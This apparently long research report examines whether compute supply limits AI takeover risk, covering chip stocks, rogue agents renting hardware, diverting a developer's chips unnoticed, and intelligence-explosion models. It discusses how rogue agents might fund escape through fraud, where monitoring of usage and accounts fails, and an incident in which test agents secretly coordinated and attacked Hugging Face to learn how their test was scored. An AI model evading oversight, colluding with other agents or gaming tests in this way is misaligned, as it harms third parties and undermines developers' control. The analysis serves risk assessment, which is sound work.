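Anthropic's spending shows how closely the number of agents a company can run depends on its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Fast revenue growth has made this possible. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $45 billion a year by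 May 2026, and that its computing bill would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. At those rates, computing took more than half of its revenue. In April, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, which will add capacity over several years.

A company in that position can't easily take a large share of its chips away from customers. If it moved half of the chips that serve customers to a secret project, it would lose revenue it needs to pay the rent, and investors or a government would have to make up the difference.

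The cloud companies that build the data centres may also struggle to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already took up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out, and Epoch AI saw no guarantee that it would keep growing rapidly after 2026.

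A financing crisis would reduce the number of new chips, but existing chips would keep running as long as they earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost. Chip rental prices would probably fall, so a developer that still had money could run more copies for the same budget. Weaker developers might fail and leave more of the computing power to the survivors or to the cloud companies. A crash would therefore have mixed effects on takeover risk, because it would slow growth in the total number of agents while making it cheaper for one well-funded company to run many of them.

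### The actual stock and the AI 2027 forecast

Dean published the forecast behind AI 2027 in 2025, and chip sales since then are a first test of its figures for chip supply. The last column of the table assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the most recent year Li measured, and that OpenAI's stock of chips grows three- to fourfold a year.

| | Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 | Estimate for the end of 2025 | End of 2027 at recent growth rates |
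|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of H100-equivalents | 100 million | 20 million sold | 135 million |
| Leading company's chips | 15 to 20 million | 1.7 million | 16 to 28 million |
| Leading company's share | 15% to 20% | About 11% of operating chips | 12% to 21% |

The world's chip stock is therefore on course to match or exceed Dean's forecast. It has to grow only about 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2025 to reach 100 million. Even if a financing crisis stopped sales growth after 2026, the stock would reach about 84 million by the end of 2027.

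How many agents those chips can run is less certain. The 6% that Dean sets aside for AI researchers is about a million H100-equivalents. Li and Bye's estimate implies that a million could run between 260,000 and 1.3 million agents on the frontier models of 2026. Dean's forecast of 600,000 to a million copies falls within that range, but his copies generate at least 430 tokens per second, while agents in 2026 usually generate a few dozen. His forecast of ordinary chip supply has held up, but his copies would reach that speed only if a company also had the purpose-built inference chips and much smaller model that he assumed.

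## Whether an AI could obtain computing power it was not given

An AI acting against its developer's wishes can't count on the world's whole supply of chips, because other people own and use them. It could leave its developer and run on chips it rents, buys or steals, or it could stay and use some of the capacity its developer already pays for.

### Earning a living outside the developer

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents escape human control, earn money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that such a population would evolve, because copies that earned more or resisted interference better would replace the rest.

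METR estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. Although the agents would not be legal persons, METR did not expect identity checks to stop them from renting or buying chips. It also estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, supplied about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. After talking to specialists, it concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of their hardware out of the authorities' reach. It therefore found no decisive barrier to a very large population of rogue agents.

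METR nonetheless decided not to prioritize this threat. It still considered the abilities involved worth measuring, since they could make other dangers from AI agents worse.

Agents' publicly reported earnings so far are tiny by comparison. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which sets out what an agent would need to support itself, cites one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At $13 per running hour, the price of a leading model in the programming tests described earlier, that would pay for about 15 hours of work. The agent would have to earn about eleven times as much to run all week, not counting storage and transaction fees, and still more to pay for a second copy.

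Copying itself is easier for an AI than obtaining a machine to run the copy. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test in which AI systems had to set up a working replica on their own. They did so on a machine they already had access to, so the test did not measure whether they could pay for one.

### What the money would buy in 2026

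According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, one H100 costs about $24,000 a year, so a rogue population with METR's estimated income of $300 million a year could rent about 12,500 of them if it spent nothing on anything else. At the advertised price, it could rent 9,700.

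The number of agents those chips could run depends mostly on the model. The totals in Li and Bye imply 0.25 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent with a frontier model, or about 15 with an efficient open-weight model.

| | Frontier model | Efficient open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per H100-equivalent | 0.25 to 1.3 | 15 |
| Agents on $300 million a year | 3,000 to 16,000 | 180,000 |
| Yearly rent for a million agents | $18 billion to $95 billion | $1.6 billion |

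These figures probably favor the rogue agents. Li and Bye assumed newer chips, which have more memory relative to their computing power than an H100, and their estimate for open models is an upper bound.

A 5% share of any known criminal market therefore could not plausibly fund a million frontier agents. A million agents on a cheap model would need several times METR's figure, which is a stretch but not absurd. So METR's conclusion that there is no decisive barrier to a very large population is more plausible for cheap models than for the best ones.

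Scarce chips make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computing power, though less than one might expect. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in September, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, that H100 rents had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, apparently because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones. A population of rogue AIs with a fixed income would have had to give up 18% of its chips that month. Newer chips have become expensive too. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. But H100 rents would have to rise tenfold to cut the population to a tenth of its size. Price swings would hurt rogue AIs mainly because they would probably have to rent from week to week, while a developer can sign a contract for several years.

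### The hardware needed to hold a frontier model

Averages like these don't show how much hardware the first copy needs. The 10-trillion-weight model in Dean's forecast for AI 2027 takes up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 63 of them. Twelve servers of eight chips each would leave about 2.7 terabytes for working context.

Renting those 96 chips at $2.74 an hour each would cost $263 an hour, or about $44,000 a week, whether they served one session or a hundred. The blogging agent's $200 would keep them running for about 45 minutes. An escaped copy of a frontier model would therefore need a large sum, a backer or stolen computing time before it could run.

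By the same forecast's memory figures, the same 96 chips could run about 107 sessions at once with 20,000 tokens of context each, at roughly $2.50 per session per hour. With 128,000 tokens each, they could run only 16, at $16 per session per hour. An income of $300 million would pay for 130 such groups of chips, or between about 2,000 and 14,000 sessions, which is close to the range in the table.

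According to Forward Future's *The 10T threshold*, five of Nvidia's coming Rubin Ultra chips, with a terabyte of memory each, could just hold the 5 terabytes of weights. It estimates that a company would need 32 to 64 of them to serve one replica to the public, because it has to process long inputs quickly and handle peaks in traffic. A rogue population could accept slower service and use fewer chips.

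Gaming cards are little help in running a model this large. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 209 of them to hold 5 terabytes. If they were spread across 27 buildings, with up to eight in each, every token would have to pass through all 27 in turn. At 20 milliseconds per step between buildings, a session would produce about two tokens per second, compared with 20 tokens per second for the slowest speed in Artificial Analysis's test of agent hardware. Many slow sessions could run side by side, but the 10% of inference capacity that METR attributed to gaming cards is far less useful for running a frontier model than an equal amount in data centres.

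Stealing the weights would not remove any of these costs, which is why Ord argued that heavy inference makes stolen weights less valuable.

### Smaller models that anyone can download

An AI using an open-weight model would not have to steal weights and would need much less hardware. Llama-3-70B's 140 gigabytes of weights fit on two H100s. Compressed to four bits per weight, the model takes up 35 gigabytes and could run on a single H100 or a pair of gaming cards. At $2.74 an hour, the blogging agent's $200 a week would rent one H100 for 73 hours, so even that small an income would cover almost half the cost of running continuously.

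Such a model might not be able to survive on its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take a person weeks, and reports that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A model with that horizon would complete a 40-hour task less than 1% of the time under either of the formulas given earlier for success on long tasks. Horizons have been lengthening fast and open models follow the leading ones, so the current gap is a poor guide to how long this barrier will last. For now, though, the models that are cheapest to run are also the least likely to manage on their own.

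A rogue copy of an open model would also have to compete with legal sellers. Anyone can download the same model and sell its work, and legal operators would probably pay less for chips because they can sign long contracts. Competition among them would push the price of the work down towards the cost of running the model, so a rogue copy that paid more for its chips would lose money. Crime might pay better, but there the copy would compete with human criminals using the same model, and its targets could afford a better model to defend themselves.

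All this supports METR's decision to rank the threat lower. The 12,500 chips in the example are less than 0.1% of those operating at the end of 2025. An AI population running on that many chips might be as hard to eliminate as a network of hackers, and it could do serious damage, but taking over would be much harder than surviving. It would face companies and governments with about a thousand times as many chips and, in most cases, more capable models. Committing more crimes to pay for its growth would attract more investigators, and sellers could become more careful about who received new chips.

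The comparison matters less in scenarios that need only a few agents. Byrnes, for instance, thinks a deadly pandemic would take far fewer than several thousand frontier agents. The main cost barrier in those scenarios is the $44,000 a week for the first set of chips, which a single successful fraud could cover.

### A small share of the developer's own chips

Agents inside the developer's data centres avoid these start-up costs because the company has already loaded the weights, pays for the chips, and has good reason to keep them running.

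Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips in 2025 could do the work of 7 million people, so 1% of that capacity could do the work of 70,000. Scaling the estimate's 90% interval the same way gives a range of 4,000 to about 3 million. Even 4,000 is about 40% of the leading AI companies' combined staff.

The estimate assumes 480,000 H100-equivalents, so 1% is about 4,800 chips. An outside population would need $115 million a year to rent that many. The lower rate implied by Li and Bye's figures, which suits long projects better, gives a workforce of roughly 5,000 to 29,000. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, 1% of the leading company's computing power would support around 170,000 very fast copies.

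An inside group of 5,000 agents could also be more dangerous than an outside group of the same size. It might be running on an unreleased model, and it could have access to the company's research code and the training of its next model, whereas an escaped copy would have only the weights it left with. If the company's computing power tripled every year, an inside group using 1% of it would go from 4,800 chips to 43,000 in two years without any effort. An outside group would have to increase its income ninefold to keep up at constant prices.

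Unauthorized spending on computing power would still show up in a company's accounts. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, 1% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $100 million, and someone in the finance department would question a new invoice of that size. But if agents used chips the company had already reserved, there would be no new invoice. The sign would instead be work that didn't get done, such as experiments that waited longer in the queue.

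The company's total spending would not reveal much either, because at Anthropic's recent rate of growth it rises by 1% in less than three days. Records that tie every job to a team, a purpose and a budget are a much better check, as long as somebody reads them. The chip shortage helps the developer here, because researchers competing for computing time have a strong interest in finding out who is using 4,800 chips and why.

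METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months.

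That judgement deserves some weight because METR saw more than outsiders usually do, although any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. It also suggests that, in early 2026, starting a small group of unauthorised agents was easier than keeping it running. A takeover plan that needs 1% of a company's chips for a year would require the agents to keep running, which METR thought the models could not yet manage.

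Usage records are less effective at detecting unauthorised work when agents do it inside authorised sessions. The number of sessions, the chips used and the bill would all match what the company expected, and only the content of the work would differ. A large case of this kind occurred at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Who paid for the attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

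OpenAI paid for the agents and had started every session for its own purposes, so none of them had to earn money, steal weights or rent chips. The 1,200 agents were at most a few percent of those it had launched. At the ratios in the table, they would have occupied between 900 and 4,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.05% to 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which is small by the standard of the diverted-share calculation.

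Any cost estimate is a guess, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model with no public price. Running all 1,200 for two days at $13 an hour per agent would have cost about $750,000, and running them for five days at $45 an hour would have cost about $6.5 million. An outside group could not easily raise that much, but for OpenAI either figure would have been a minor part of the cost of testing its models.

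The agents also used some computing power that belonged to others. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and METR describes them using a workspace that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. So Hugging Face and that customer paid for a little of the activity. This did not bring the agents closer to independence, because running a program on someone's server takes very little computing power, and the models directing the attack still needed OpenAI's chips for every token.

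The first message on the agents' main message board dates from the evening of July 8, and activity peaked on July 11. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the runs ended at the same moment for reasons METR doesn't know, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that METR had identified. Messages about the attack then fell sharply, and the last meaningful activity against Hugging Face came on July 13. The agents had no chips of their own, so they could not keep running after their sessions ended.

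OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures the next day, a week after the attack had ended. The bill did not alert the company. An earlier episode had been discovered partly because of heavy resource use. Agents in another round of the same test were so active that they knocked out an internal service on July 4, which set off an alert the next day. OpenAI took the service offline and made changes, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The outage is evidence that heavy resource use can draw attention to agents, but the later attack did not use enough to be noticed in this way.

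Reading the evidence afterwards was also expensive. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. In six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing, or around $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. A company could not afford to study every session it runs this closely, but it could check most of them with cheaper models and save the expensive analysis for the suspicious ones.

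The individual runs ended within days, but the behaviour lasted longer. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, in both training runs and tests. When the company launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, some of them found the board and soon joined the attack. The group therefore grew through OpenAI's ordinary schedule of tests, without any agent in it having to start a new copy. A project that new agents can find and take up may continue for as long as the company keeps launching them.

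## Whether automated AI research can outrun a shortage of computing power

The number of agents that a given set of chips can run depends on how efficient the models are, and until recently people did nearly all the work of improving them. If AI systems took over that work, a company with enough chips for only a few human-level copies might soon be able to run a great many without buying more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this case in 2025, arguing that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

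### When the loop speeds up

Automated researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones. These researchers then look for the next improvement. But they find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the algorithms four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many automated researchers. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the algorithms only 1.4 times as efficient, and the workforce grows too slowly to keep up as the remaining problems get harder.

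Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a formula for how long each doubling of efficiency takes:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of research by 2^p. The exponent p is below 1 because people or agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to share chips for experiments. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days and that p = 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by about 23%.

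| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 days | 90 days | 81 days | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 | 100 days | 97 days | 93 days | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 100 days | 123 days | 152 days | 8.3 years |

Three doublings let the company run eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and ten let it run about a thousand times as many. The first three take 271 days if r is 2 and 375 days if r is 0.5, a difference that would be hard to notice at the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same condition as a "reproduction number" above or below 1. It points out that the loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

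### Davidson's model

Davidson and Houlden start with an AI system that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They then hold the company's chips fixed and simulate what happens to its software, drawing three uncertain inputs at random many times:

- The new workforce makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
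- The value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while, in about 60% of cases.
- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches a fundamental limit. As it approaches the limit, r falls to zero.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that automated AI research has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The chances of doing so within four months are about 40% and 10%. These are years of total progress at recent rates, and Davidson and Houlden credit half of that progress to software and half to extra computing power. Three years of total progress from software alone therefore means six years of software progress.

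They also use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to translate this into copies. Six years of total progress might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million far better ones at 120 times human speed. This thousandfold increase in the number of researchers would require no new chips. Achieving it by tripling the company's chips every year would take more than six years.

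Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The median r of 1.2 is so close to 1 that a modest error would turn acceleration into a slowdown. They also assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe or legal. But a real company would probably keep adding chips, which would make progress faster. Their forecast is more cautious than the one in *AI 2027*. By their rough comparison, the model gives about a 20% chance that progress will be faster than that scenario's median forecast.

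### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop with existing data. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only when that gain also doubles the company's research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

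The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the evidence that AI made engineers faster was still inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, a gain of 9% per point, compounded. They would have had to work about nine times as fast to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

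The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. The paper assumes that they become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which makes r equal to 1. But it also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would already be enough. The gain per point has also been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

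More direct evidence came in November from METR's study of research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

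This is stronger evidence than a survey of engineers because it comes from measuring the models they produced, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A doubling also doesn't show that r is above 1, because a large one-off gain from better tools would look the same for a while.

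### Research also needs chips for experiments

An AI researcher with a promising idea has to test it, often by training a model. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a company multiplied its researchers without adding chips, many of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula, with labour and computing power weighted equally, is:

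Research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing. The table shows how much research effort grows when only labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| σ = 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
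| σ = 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research effort. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on that effort, which a company can raise only by adding chips or finding ways to learn more from each experiment. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, so in their model the fixed stock of chips slows research but never caps it. They acknowledge that much depends on this assumption.

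*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The method relies on changes in relative prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing per researcher.

One study fitted two models of AI research and got opposite answers. In the simpler model, labour and computing were substitutes, so adding automated researchers could keep speeding up research without more chips. The other model accounted for the growing size of leading AI systems, since useful experiments may have to be run at close to that size. In that model, labour and computing were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back.

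Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The data came from companies that were adding staff and chips at the same time. None of them multiplied its researchers a hundredfold on the same hardware, so both models extrapolate far beyond the data. The best test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. It would be expensive, although AI agents could stand in for some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

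One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps if discoveries made with small models also work on large ones, but they may not. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

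They describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the scale of the available training compute. If a company's algorithms become 100 times better but its training compute doesn't grow, its models don't improve at all. If it then gets ten times as much training compute, its models improve as much as they would have from a hundredfold increase in compute alone, because the company can now use some of its earlier discoveries. Nobody knows how close reality is to this case. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because their companies kept building larger ones, and they might look for different algorithms if the models stopped growing.

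METR's findings at Anthropic count against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour could not have roughly doubled the pace of research if chips were already holding it back severely. He adds that a bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. With equal weights in the formula above and σ at 0.5, extra labour can at most double the pace, so a company could get close to that limit without noticing anything unusual until its progress stopped accelerating.

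Returns to labour already appear to be diminishing. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that had been an eightfold increase in useful research labour, it would have sped up progress 1.9-fold with p at 0.3, close to what METR found. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the comparison suggests that a company needs many more AI researchers for a modest speedup.

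### How well researchers can divide the work

Automated AI research could be limited by how well the work can be divided, as well as by the supply of chips for experiments. Trammell (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can do everything twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Extra researchers are useful only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

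Trammell disputes the assumption in standard models, including Davidson and Houlden's, that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even allowing for some duplication of work. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. He therefore adds "parallelisation technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work on a problem together. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

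If parallelisation technology improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for acceleration, an r above 1, still applies. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, progress accelerates later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that last case, an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 would still rule one out.

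Some of the delay comes from experiments that have to run in order. If a new design needs eight month-long rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last, it will take at least eight months. A million researchers could explore far more designs in that time than a thousand could, but they couldn't finish any sooner. Faster chips or better training methods would shorten each round, while more chips of the same kind might only let the company run more projects at once.

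Davidson and Houlden tested a related problem, the time it takes to retrain each new AI system from scratch. For this test, they assumed that the company uses some of its software progress to shorten training runs. Their main conclusion, that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, still held. This result answers the objection about training time, but not the one about coordination.

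AI researchers may also be too similar to one another. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and favour the same ideas, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Similarly, when METR measured expenditure horizons, extra copies of an agent seemed to run out of improvements to find. Still, AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and developers may learn to make their thinking more varied. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to AI researchers, followed by a limit that rises more slowly.

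There is very little evidence on where that limit is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and seeing when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. His argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which a million copies make as much progress as a million researchers, but until someone runs this test, it provides no estimate of how much to lower those forecasts.

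### What METR's November tests measured

The loop also depends on how much of the research AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that publicly available models' time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

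If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work in about nine months and a year of work in just under two years. The pace looks more reliable than the 27-hour starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the starting point could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

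Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models crossing that easier range, but this can't explain growth at today's much longer horizons.

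These horizons don't measure judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because it may take months to discover that the choice was bad.

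Weak judgement could stop the loop even if AI did everything else. Suppose half the computing power in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. If AI eliminated the computing power needed for the first process, training would become only twice as efficient, and then the gains would end. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI might get much better at improving algorithms, which computers can test automatically, without improving as much at the messier work that matters in the rest of the economy.

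Time horizons also do not measure how much faster research goes on a fixed number of chips, or how well thousands of agents can share a project. An agent that completes a 27-hour task in half its attempts may be very useful to a researcher, but if checking the result takes a week-long training run, the supply of chips still limits how fast the research can go.

### How soon copies could become plentiful

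The first human-level systems may be too scarce to start the loop at full speed. Davidson and Houlden start with 30 copies per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 900 people per researcher. With p at 0.3, that workforce speeds up research about eightfold, which matches their median. If running the system took 100 times as much computing power, the same chips would supply the equivalent of only nine people per researcher and speed up research about twofold.

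The table shows how long it would then take before the company could run 100 times as many copies on the same chips. As before, it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year without AI's help, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in 4.2 years.

| r | If research starts 8 times as fast | If research starts twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.9 years |
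| 0.5 | 14 months | 4.5 years |

For a hundredfold gap, the initial speed matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. Expensive inference therefore delays a large population of copies both because the company starts with fewer copies and because those copies take longer to make themselves cheaper to run. The right-hand column may exaggerate the delay, because cheaper models just short of human level will already be doing much of the research. The table also assumes that the company uses better algorithms to run more copies rather than to make each copy more capable.

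If neither experiments nor coordination holds research back, a takeover that needs many copies of an AI could become possible within months of the first human-level system. That is less time than it takes to build a data centre, so governments that track chip sales and construction would see nothing unusual. Safety researchers would also lose most of the period in which Ord hoped they could study expensive systems before cheap ones spread. Anthropic is working towards this kind of automation, and its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI that can build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

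If experiments are the bottleneck, the same population would have to wait for more chips, probably for years, and outsiders could follow the build-up through chip sales and electricity use. The change might still come suddenly if algorithms work only at larger scales, because a company could spend years collecting discoveries it can't use and then see its models improve sharply when a new data centre opens.

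Trammell's limit restricts how much research a group of copies can do together, not how many can run, so it affects timing differently. Watching thousands of people or searching thousands of computer systems for weaknesses is far easier to divide among copies than inventing a new training method. A company could therefore have enough copies for a takeover that relies on numbers while its research is still too slow to produce a much more capable system.

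Davidson is still unsure whether automated AI research would create an accelerating feedback loop, but he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't. If algorithms alone improved that much faster, the same chips could run a hundred times as many copies after 1.4 to 2.1 years instead of 4.2.
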